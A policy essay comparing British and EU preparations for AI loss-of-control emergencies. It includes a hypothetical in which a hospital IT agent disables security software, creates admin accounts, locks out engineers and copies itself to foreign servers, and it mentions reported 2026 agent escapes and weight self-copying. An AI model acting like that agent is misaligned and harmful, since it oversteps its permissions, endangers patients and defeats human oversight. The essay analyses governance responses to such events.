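- On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

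The vendor ban closely resembles Britain's policy on Huawei because both concern an untrusted supplier. The October amendment is more of a departure, because officials would investigate how an AI system behaved even if nobody hostile had built or used it.

Its reach is debatable. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticised a new clause tabled in the same period, apparently the same one, as a way to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, and argued that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. That breadth is a reasonable concern, especially if ministers settle the details later in secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely. But a power that applied only within Britain would miss most of the leading developers.

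By late October, the government had proposed amending the bill, but the law had not yet changed. The table compares the main requests from RAND Europe and CLTR with the government's public position at that time.

| Request | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A clear definition of loss of control | A one-line description in a press release |
| A threshold for starting an emergency response | None published; response plans in development |
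| Reports of serious AI incidents | Ministers considering how organisations could report near misses |
| Power to get information from AI companies | Amendment tabled, with details to follow |
| Power to restrict access to a model | Ministers exploring it |
| Emergency exercises with AI companies | None announced |

Other governments have gone further on some of these points. The Future Society, a research organisation, notes that California, New York and the EU require AI incident reporting, but adds that "reporting is not response". According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics. The British register has no equivalent entry, although listing a risk doesn't prove that a government has a workable plan for it.

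### An AI agent in a hospital network

A hypothetical case shows how British arrangements would work. One company runs the computers of 12 hospitals and uses an AI agent, based on an American developer's model, to install updates and repair faults. One Friday evening, an engineer tells the agent to restore a failing records system as fast as possible. Security software keeps blocking the agent's changes, so the agent disables it and creates new administrator accounts. When engineers try to intervene, the agent locks them out. It also starts copies of itself on rented servers abroad so that the work can continue. By midnight, staff in all 12 hospitals have lost access to test results and drug charts.

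In the first hours, nurses and doctors switch to paper, and the hospitals postpone operations and send some ambulances elsewhere. NHS bodies already have to plan for emergencies, and British arrangements are strongest at this stage.

The IT company tries to cut off the agent's access. If the company followed the NCSC's August advice, the agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, and engineers may be able to stop it in minutes. If the agent is using a shared administrator account, the engineers may have to lock out everyone, including the people trying to repair the system.

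**Reporting and escalation.** The hospitals call the NCSC. The attack looks ordinary at first, with disabled security software and unknown administrator accounts. Treating it as ordinary is probably right for the first few hours, because the immediate steps are much the same. Under the bill as introduced, regulated organisations would send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. An agent could do a great deal in 24 hours, so the response would depend heavily on people calling sooner than the bill requires.

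The health department leads on the disruption to patients. The NCSC handles the technical investigation, and AISI has the people most likely to understand why the agent behaved as it did. But ministers have not said publicly which department leads on the agent itself, including the copies running abroad. The new Cabinet committee on AI could decide this in advance. Otherwise the Cabinet Office would have to decide that night, and could take charge itself until a department was ready. If the trouble spread to a water supplier served by the same IT company, ministers would almost certainly use COBR.

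The government now needs the American developer to suspend the agent's access to the model, hand over its records, and check whether other customers' agents are doing the same thing. The company would probably help without a legal order, to protect its reputation. Legal powers would matter if it disputed the cause, responded slowly at the weekend, or refused to suspend the model for every customer while engineers investigated.

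British law offers ministers several partial answers:

- The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is about people who knowingly gain unauthorised access to computers. Here the engineer asked for a repair, so the police may have no suspect.
- Under the Civil Contingencies Act, disruption of health services can count as an emergency. Ministers could make temporary regulations if the need was urgent and existing law might not be enough. They did not do so even during Covid-19, and a company in California might ignore them.
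- If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill became law and the incident threatened national security, ministers could direct organisations that it regulates, probably including the IT company. Whether they could also direct the developer would depend on the final text.

The powers extend only to systems that a British organisation controls, roughly speaking. Officials would have to ask cloud companies and other governments for help in dealing with the copies abroad. CLTR's claim that ministers lack the necessary powers therefore seems right about foreign developers and servers, but too strong about the hospitals and their suppliers.

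Recovery would take more than turning the computers back on. The agent may have altered patients' records, so staff would have to compare them with backups before trusting a drug dose. Someone would also need to find out why the agent ignored the engineers. *A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) describes one way to investigate this, in which a government agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary and afterwards have the authority to investigate the cause, with extensive access to test the model's responses. The October amendment has a similar aim.

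A good exercise would expose most of these problems in an afternoon, and Britain has a strong record of running emergency exercises. The Cabinet Office's July progress report described Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and plans for a 2027 home defence exercise involving everyone from local responders to ministers. The report listed no national exercise on an AI emergency, though officials may have held smaller ones in private.

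AISI has helped other governments practise for an AI emergency, working with RAND Europe and the Canadian institute Mila to develop exercises for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. The same format would suit British ministers, especially if an AI company sent someone who could say what the company would actually do when the government contacted it.

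### Emergency law and the call for an AI bill

The government is reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act and has asked the public and emergency planners for their views. The Cabinet Office says officials want "targeted changes" and will report in March 2027. They are also considering a larger role for mayors. The review's published aims do not mention AI, but it would be a natural place to ask whether emergency regulations could work against a foreign software company within hours. A separate update on what the government expects of lead departments was due in autumn 2026, and would be an easier place to say who is responsible for a runaway AI agent.

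In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill without waiting for the review. Peers also urged the government to take emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, calling these powers a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

A "kill switch" is less simple than the name suggests. Most people use the leading closed models through the developer's computers, so a minister given the power could order the developer to stop serving British customers, or all customers. That would work in the hospital case as long as the agent's copies still depended on the developer's service. It would not work on an open model that people had already downloaded, because each copy runs separately.

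A shutdown could also cause an emergency. If many hospitals depended on the same model, turning it off would disrupt all of them, including those where it was working properly. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. That would take years, but hospitals could start by keeping the ability to work without any particular model. A minister is much more likely to use a switch if the disruption to hospitals would be brief and manageable.

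### Preparation and rules on developers

CLTR argued that since Britain seemed unlikely to control how companies built their AI models, it should prepare for the consequences. Shaffer Shane told TIME that this meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want".

Critics of this approach can reply that governments can act earlier against AI risks than against floods. Flood planners concentrate on defences and evacuation because they cannot stop the rain. A company chooses to train and release a model, and a government could require it to take precautions first. If containment might fail once an AI system has gained enough resources, as RAND Europe's researchers warned, the best time to act is before release. Even a good response plan could do harm if ministers treated it as a reason to delay such rules.

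The House of Lords Library described several proposals for acting earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted testing of general-purpose models to be compulsory before release, and wanted regulators to be able to intervene when a model posed serious risks. The Center for AI Safety suggested making cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their computers. This would give those companies a reason to look for the copies in the hospital example before any government asked them to.

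Ministers have answered that much of the law already applies, as Baroness Lloyd repeated in February 2026. But rules on data protection or equality have little to do with an agent that breaks out of its test environment. In March, Narayan said the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. His language was firmer by October, when he promised in the Cabinet Office announcement to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control.

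For now, that last instruction is only a request. AISI's testing also still depends on cooperation. Narayan said officials had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release, including talks at a gathering of developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a legal right to test models would not have needed to negotiate for access.

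The government has a better argument than the one about existing law. Most leading developers are American, and Britain could spend years trying to enforce strict rules on them, or lose early access to their models by trying. But Britain can make its hospitals and power companies more resilient without anyone's permission. Those preparations would also help against an open model from a developer who ignored British law, or against a danger the people writing the rules had not foreseen. Britain should do this work whether or not it also regulates developers.

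The March test, which requires evidence of serious gaps, is a less convincing reason to wait. A lawyer could establish, without waiting for an accident, that ministers have no clear power to make a foreign developer suspend a model. A response plan also needs rules of its own, requiring developers to report incidents, hand over information and suspend a model when ordered. The disagreement is mainly about duties that would apply before anything has gone wrong, such as compulsory testing. Burnham's proposal for independent checks on developers would cover some of these, but he is seeking it through an international agreement that may not be ready until late 2027.

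## The EU AI Act and the same risks under product and rights law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models before anything has gone wrong, a kind of legal duty British ministers were still debating in late 2026. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. British and American companies must also follow it if they sell AI in the EU. European legislators started from the rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, rather than from a list of national emergencies.

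### AI as a product

To sell a toy in the EU, a manufacturer must show that the toy meets common safety requirements. It can then put the CE mark on the toy and sell it in every member state. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, used the same model for AI in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites two treaty articles as its legal basis. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely, and Article 16 concerns personal data. According to the Council of the European Union, the Act creates a single market for trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

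Fundamental rights are an unusual subject for product law, which usually deals with harms such as physical injury from a faulty appliance. In its overview, *AI Act*, the European Commission explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly when they applied for a job or a public benefit.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines risk in an ordinary way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* shows that the EU's 2023 law on general product safety has almost the same definition. British officials use the same two quantities for the axes of their chart.

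The two systems differ much more in what counts as harm. *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, includes physical, psychological, social and economic damage to individuals as well as to the public. One person who loses a job offer because of a biased program has suffered the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent.

### What a company must do before it sells a system

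Legislators did most of the sorting themselves, by listing uses of AI in the law. They created four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of CCTV images to build face-recognition databases
- **High risk:** uses that could seriously affect health, safety or rights, such as sorting CVs, marking exams, assessing credit or assisting in surgery
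- **Limited risk:** systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, which must be open about being AI or about what they have made
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, with almost no new duties

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann explains these controls through the principles of precaution, which justifies checks before anyone has proved harm, and proportionality, which keeps them in line with the danger.

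Suppose a Spanish company develops software that ranks job applicants, and a public hospital in Lisbon wants to use it. The company is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". Under the high-risk rules, the company must identify the software's risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also check its data for bias, keep technical records, test for accuracy and security, and design the software so a person can oversee it.

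The company then carries out a conformity assessment to show it has met these requirements. It can usually do this itself for hiring software, while an independent "notified body" would normally check a surgical robot. After the assessment, the company can add the CE mark, register the software in an EU database and sell it. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign trained staff to oversee the system. As a public body, it must also assess the effects on applicants' rights before using the system.

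After the sale, the company has to monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents. A substantial change to the software can require a new assessment, and national authorities can order the company to withdraw the product.

### The Act and the register compared

A British risk owner and a European AI provider both have to imagine what could go wrong, but they do it for different purposes.

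| | EU AI Act | NSRA and National Risk Register |
|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | A product and its intended use | An emergency scenario for the whole country |
| Whose harm counts | Anyone whose health, safety or rights the product affects | The public, if the harm is large enough to challenge central government |
| Who has the main duty | The company that develops the product, then the organisation that uses it | The lead government department |
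| Period covered | From before the sale until the product leaves the market | The next two or five years |
| Legal effect | Bans, conditions of sale, fines and withdrawal | None on companies; it guides public planning |

The British method would miss most of what could go wrong with the hiring software, because none of its seven dimensions of impact covers rights. If a biased program rejected 10,000 qualified women, officials could score the public outrage and perhaps the economic cost, but not the discrimination itself.

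The product method has the opposite weakness. It works well when one company controls the thing that might cause harm, but not for hazards that nobody makes, such as solar storms. AI products that are acceptable individually can also be dangerous in combination. If 200 hospitals bought the same scheduling system, each purchase could be lawful and sensible, yet one fault could stop operations across a country. An emergency planner would notice this dependence sooner than the provider, which mainly sees that its customers are satisfied.

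The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides, since Britain has product and equality laws, and EU countries carry out their own national risk assessments. The useful difference is that, for AI, the EU placed duties on companies, while Britain mostly gave work to its own officials.

### Why the Act leaves out national security

The EU can make laws only where its member states have given it the power. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union keeps national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act therefore does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* gives the wording of this exclusion.

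*Recital 24*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives legislators' reasons for excluding military and national-security AI from the Act. They cited the Treaty on European Union and the particular needs of security agencies, and they thought public international law was a better framework for AI in armed conflict.

The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The Commission's first draft excluded only systems for military purposes. The civil-liberties group ECNL (2022) found even this unclear, because the treaty provisions the draft referred to never defined military purposes. Member states wanted national security excluded as well.

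The AI Act's national-security exclusion may go further than EU law allows. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, compares it with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that governments could rely on the national-security exception only for things they did themselves, and that EU law still applied when they made private companies help. The AI Act exempts private contractors too, so the court might narrow the exclusion.

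Vogiatzoglou also doubted that anyone could reliably separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. The court considers a threat to national security to be serious and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are more general and permanent. This distinction somewhat resembles the British one between acute and chronic risks, and is just as awkward to apply to AI. A developer can hardly know at the time of sale which kind of threat its customer will use the system against.

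The exclusion is narrower than it may sound. A company that sells the same system to an intelligence agency and a police force has to comply with the Act. The exclusion also depends on what AI is used for, so it does not remove a whole class of hazards. The EU can regulate a commercial chatbot that could help a terrorist, because the chatbot is a product on the European market.

EU politicians also talk about security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, warned in July 2026 that AI could find software flaws in minutes or hours, and that attackers could use those flaws to endanger infrastructure and society (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

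The treaties prevent the EU from copying the British arrangement. The Commission has no equivalent of MI5 or GCHQ, and it could not have based its AI law on a classified assessment of threats to the nation. Even legislators who thought of AI mainly as a security problem would have needed Article 114 or a similar legal basis. The form of the Act therefore reflects the powers legislators had, and is weak evidence of how Europeans think about AI.

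### The most capable models

The Act's 2021 draft covered particular uses of AI and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Those were added after ChatGPT's release. A negotiating text from the European Parliament, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined "foundation models" as a separate category. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed its negotiating position in June 2023 and reached a deal with the member states on 9 December, five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

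The European Commission cites recital 110 of the final Act when it gives examples of large-scale risk, including "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models. The recital repeats almost word for word a phrase from the summit's Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had helped to negotiate.

The Act calls these dangers "systemic risks". They come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and can seriously affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

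The threshold measures training compute rather than danger, so it can include models that pose little risk and miss others that are dangerous. A company may contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the figure suggests (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

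Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets these duties.

The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with such a model must examine:

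- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers have to apply this definition, though it is far from a full theory of the problem. For each risk, a company writes scenarios, tests the model, and decides in advance what level of risk it would not accept. British departments write similar scenarios for the NSRA, but under the Code the company that wants to sell the model writes them.

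The Code also addresses when to report an incident that has caused no visible damage, a problem British planners had not solved. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another computer.

So a legally binding EU system covers a hazard that the British register does not list separately. Britain had some influence on the EU's approach. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the only frontier AI researcher in Britain's technology department, was a vice-chair of the same group. Markus Anderljung, a contributor to *Future Proof*, was a vice-chair of another.

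The pattern continues in the Commission's panel of 60 independent scientists. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists as members Bengio, Anderljung and Cassidy Nelson, who worked on the biosecurity part of *Future Proof*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had joined Toby Ord in asking Britain for a Chief Risk Officer. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Much the same group of researchers had been heard in both Britain and Brussels, and in Brussels they were able to put their concerns into a code backed by law.

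### Enforcement and delays in late 2026

The product-safety part of the Act is running late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July 2026, attributes the delay to slow work on technical standards and on the national systems for assessing products. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

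The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. By December 2026, the developer of a frontier model had to assess the risk of losing control of it, while the Spanish company in the earlier example could still sell its hiring software without a conformity assessment, although existing laws on discrimination and data protection did apply. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from a system that supposedly addresses everyday harms first.

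The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The Commission specifically mentioned AI acting outside human control when it announced the start of enforcement.

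The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, which covers the technical means by which companies must give officials and outside experts access to a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has no equivalent right of access.

The institute may still be better at using such access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in June that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. National authorities were further behind. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

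The incidents of summer 2026 were the AI Office's first hard case. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The office sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

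OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that the AI Office considered these insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

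By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened either. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the investigations could begin that month or slip to January.

The Commission might lose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. Several lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers what happened, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question.

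The European Commission has at least two possible replies. People familiar with its thinking said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. Whether either argument applies would depend on which models were involved and what else the companies were using them for.

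The dispute shows a limit of product law, which was written around the moment of sale. A capable AI agent can break into another company's computers months before the agent goes on sale. A risk register avoids this problem because it covers emergencies whether or not the product that caused them was on sale.

Some critics also doubt how much the rules can achieve while companies assess themselves. The Future Society and two other groups argued in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That seems right, because a duty to look for loss of control is much weaker if nobody outside the company can tell whether it looked carefully.

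### AI help with a biological weapon

Both systems cover the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so it is a good hazard for comparing them.

In the EU, the company begins the process. Suppose a developer has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and wants to sell access to it in Europe. Following the Code, it writes a scenario in which someone with a biology degree uses the model to get past laboratory steps that usually defeat beginners. It then tests the scenario with a harmless substitute task. Say 10 of 50 volunteers succeed with only an internet search, and 20 of 50 succeed with the model.

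The model has doubled the success rate in the test. The company must decide whether that is acceptable, and what safeguards would make it so. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users for suspicious patterns, or limit the model's biology features to approved laboratories. It must also protect the model from thieves, who could remove the safeguards. If the AI Office finds the company's work inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, order more safeguards and, in an extreme case, take the model off the market.

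British officials start with the attack. They already have scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* connects AI to those scenarios. AI mainly affects officials' estimate of what an attacker can do.

Suppose officials had put the chance of a particular biological attack at 0.3% over two years, and decided that AI doubled it to 0.6%. Both figures fall in the band from 0.2% to 1%, so the likelihood score would stay at 2. The bands are so wide that a doubling will often leave the score unchanged. Officials could still record the change in the text of the assessment, but a minister looking at the chart would not see it.

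(The doubling in the company's test would not justify a doubling here anyway, since laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs.)

The British assessment leads to preparations such as stocks of medicine, hospital capacity and decontamination teams. But the process does not oblige a developer to change its model, even if the AI Security Institute finds a problem with it.

Each system has gaps that the other partly covers. A terrorist might use an open model from a developer that ignores EU law, or one that uses too little computing power to meet the AI Act's threshold. The British scenario would include that attacker because it does not depend on who made the tool. The EU's approach could stop a dangerous feature from reaching the public, which hospital planning cannot do. If those safeguards failed, patients in Lyon would depend on French emergency plans, just as patients in Leeds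 would depend on British ones, because the AI Act does not cover treating victims.

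## Does the national-security habit explain Britain's framing?

The EU wrote loss of control into a code backed by law, although its treaties leave national security to the member states. A government can therefore take the most dangerous AI models seriously without treating them as a security matter. But Britain took them seriously earlier, and it put the director of GCHQ on the advisory board of the team responsible. Its security tradition may explain the difference, but so may several other things happening in London in 2023.

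### The case for the security explanation

The most convincing version of the claim is that British institutions were ready for the idea of catastrophic AI, whoever first suggested it. By 2023 officials had long been describing disasters that had never happened and comparing them with floods or terrorist attacks. When AI company leaders ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war that year, British planners already had a pandemic at the top of their impact scale, so they could understand the comparison whether or not they agreed with it.

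The government also had people with relevant experience. The director of the Frontier AI Taskforce had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. GCHQ and the national security staff could advise on subjects such as biological weapons, about which outside researchers could learn only a limited amount. Without such people, a minister who heard that a new technology might kill everyone could easily have left the matter to technology regulators.

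British officials already had these methods in 2017, when AI policy was about growth and ethics, and in April 2023, when ministers wanted the taskforce mainly to help the economy. The methods therefore can't by themselves explain why the framing then changed in a few weeks.

There are at least five rival explanations. This is roughly what one would expect to find if each were the main cause:

| Explanation | When the focus should have begun | Who should have led it | What should have worried them |
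|---|---|---|---|
| Security habit | Well before 2023, as officials reviewed new risks | Intelligence officials and emergency planners | Hostile states, terrorists and sudden emergencies |
| Extreme-risk researchers | Once they had access to ministers, from about 2020 | The researchers and people they knew | Loss of control and engineered diseases |
| Search for a role after Brexit | After Britain left the EU in 2020 | Diplomats and the prime minister's staff | Any subject on which Britain could lead |
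| Access to AI companies | When the companies raised the alarm | Company leaders and the officials who dealt with them | Future models more than products already on sale |
| Rishi Sunak's own choices | After he took office in October 2022, fading once he left | His advisers and appointees | Whatever had persuaded him |
| Alignment with Washington | Just after American policy changed | Officials with American counterparts | The same risks as the Americans |

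### The researchers and the prime minister

The security agencies' public record does not fit the first row well. The National Security Council made two decisions about Huawei in 2020, but there is no sign that it was discussing dangerous AI models. The NCSC published its first detailed forecast about AI after the Bletchley summit. MI5 apparently did not mention AI escaping human control in an annual update until 2025. Officials may have discussed the subject in secret much earlier, but it would then be odd that their published work was almost entirely about attackers.

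Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, attended the first day of the summit and praised it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. But he called himself a "securo-pragmatist", meaning someone who sees AI as a set of mostly useful technologies with separate problems. In his view, there was no single thing called AI safety, because lost jobs, disinformation and military AI need different remedies. He also thought the existential threat was probably remote.

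Martin drew this lesson from cyber security. Governments had once warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and, while preparing for it, paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data every day. His security experience had made him less receptive to warnings of an AI catastrophe. He was only one retired official, and the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 make his view look too relaxed. Still, if British security training led people to the frontier framing, he should have been among the first to adopt it.

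Sunak's guest list is also hard to explain by a security habit. He invited China to Bletchley, which Martin described as a very big call. In the Huawei case, British officials treated a technology as a security problem because China was involved. At the summit, Sunak treated China as a government whose agreement he needed.

The influence of extreme-risk researchers fits the record better. They had asked for AI expertise in government since 2020, and people from their network later took senior jobs at the institute. Their influence is also the simplest explanation for the research on loss of control, which no security agency is known to have requested. But they did not write British policy alone. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for the summit, thanks eight outside reviewers. They included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both worried about losing control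 of AI, but also Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, and Alexander Babuta, who studied technology and national security at the Alan Turing Institute.

Timing also weakens the case that the researchers explain Britain's framing. By the end of 2022, their campaign had won a sentence in a national strategy and a longer assessment period for some risks. They got a well-funded team only after ChatGPT had made AI famous and Sunak had taken an interest.

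Sunak's decisions match the timing almost to the month. He met the company leaders in May 2023, and in June he announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted how precisely his government had limited the summit to general-purpose models at the research frontier. But he didn't sound like a convert. In a speech reported in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, he said the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over.

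Sunak's choices can explain how the focus on loss of control began, but not why it survived two changes of prime minister. Labour kept the institute and its work on loss of control after Sunak lost the election in July 2024. In November 2026 Andy Burnham went further than Sunak had, making human control the first of his four guardrails.

### Brexit, the AI companies and Washington

Just before the summit, Patrick Hinton wrote in *The AI Safety Summit and Security* (2023) that observers saw the event as a British attempt to become a technology hub and a leader in AI development. Martin thought that at the height of the Brexit crisis, few people would have expected other countries to let Britain lead on AI governance in 2023.

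The wish for an international role explains why Sunak wanted to host a summit much better than it explains his choice of subject. Britain also helped build agreement on the first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). A government that only wanted influence could have specialised in human rights. However, Britain had less competition on frontier AI, because the EU was already well ahead on general AI law.

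Brexit probably mattered more by removing the EU's AI Act as an alternative. If Britain had still been a member state, the Act would have applied to it, and British officials would have spent much of 2023 negotiating the text. Outside the EU, ministers had to decide for themselves what British AI policy should be about.

The companies' influence is harder to judge. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and for nine years DeepMind's presence in London did not lead ministers to worry about extinction. Then, in 2023, some company leaders said publicly that their technology might be that dangerous. Meta disagreed, and sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, to Bletchley to argue for a much more optimistic view. Sunak could therefore choose which company leaders to believe.

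Some people suspected that those warning about AI were acting out of self-interest. *In de greep van AI* (2024), by the Dutch security think tank HCSS, said the idea that superintelligent systems could harm people was gaining ground among scientists. It called the idea controversial, partly because companies and countries might have their own reasons for drawing attention to AI. The suspicion is reasonable, since a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and most of the researchers Hogarth hired had been giving the same warning for years without a product to sell.

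Access to AI companies did shape what Britain could do. It is much easier to set up a team to test frontier models if a leading developer has its headquarters in the same city and the prime minister can get the heads of two others to visit. The Dutch government has told parliament that the Netherlands depends on American providers for the most advanced AI.

American influence explains little about 2023, because Britain moved first. Sunak announced his summit in June, and Washington published its most detailed AI policy just before the event. British newspapers said the Americans had upstaged Sunak, but Martin thought the summit had probably pushed Washington to act. In a speech that week, Vice-President Kamala Harris put more weight on practical risks than Sunak did in his public remarks.

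By February 2025, American politics had probably affected British choices such as the institute's new name and the decision not to sign the Paris statement. It affected the institute's research less. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, reports that the international network of AI safety institutes weakened as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. The British institute still continued to study loss of control.

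### The Netherlands

EU member states also assess national risks, and the Dutch do it in much the same way as the British. A network of analysts, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, prepares the assessment for the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security. Its members include both main intelligence services, the public health institute and the research organisation TNO. The network's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) contains more than 60 scenarios under nine themes, each rated by experts on five-point scales of likelihood and impact. Attacks and accidents appear on the same chart, as they do in Britain.

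If this habit were enough to produce the frontier framing, the Netherlands, which shares the habit, should have adopted the framing too. None of the scenarios in the Dutch assessment is about AI. Its analysts mention advanced AI-based cyber attacks only as a "latent threat", one that may develop later. The omission is not surprising, because they held their expert sessions in early 2022, before ChatGPT. The British assessment from later that year had no AI scenario either.

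Two years later, the same network, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, published *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), a review of what had changed. It examined seven technologies, including AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The analysts were mainly concerned about disinformation, a technology race between states, the power of large companies, and AI that searches for weaknesses in the computer systems of vital infrastructure.

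The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) then addressed loss of control directly in *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). They said AI was likely to strengthen nearly all existing threats. They did not think AI was a danger in itself and said it would certainly not mean the end of humanity. They judged that autonomous AI gaining control over people was no threat to national security for the time being. They called the chance that it would ever become one "very small", but did not rule it out because new models could already do some of the relevant tasks.

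The Dutch services described this possibility in print ten months before the head of MI5 raised it in a speech, and in more detail than the speech did. They had considered the idea and decided that people misusing AI would matter much more.

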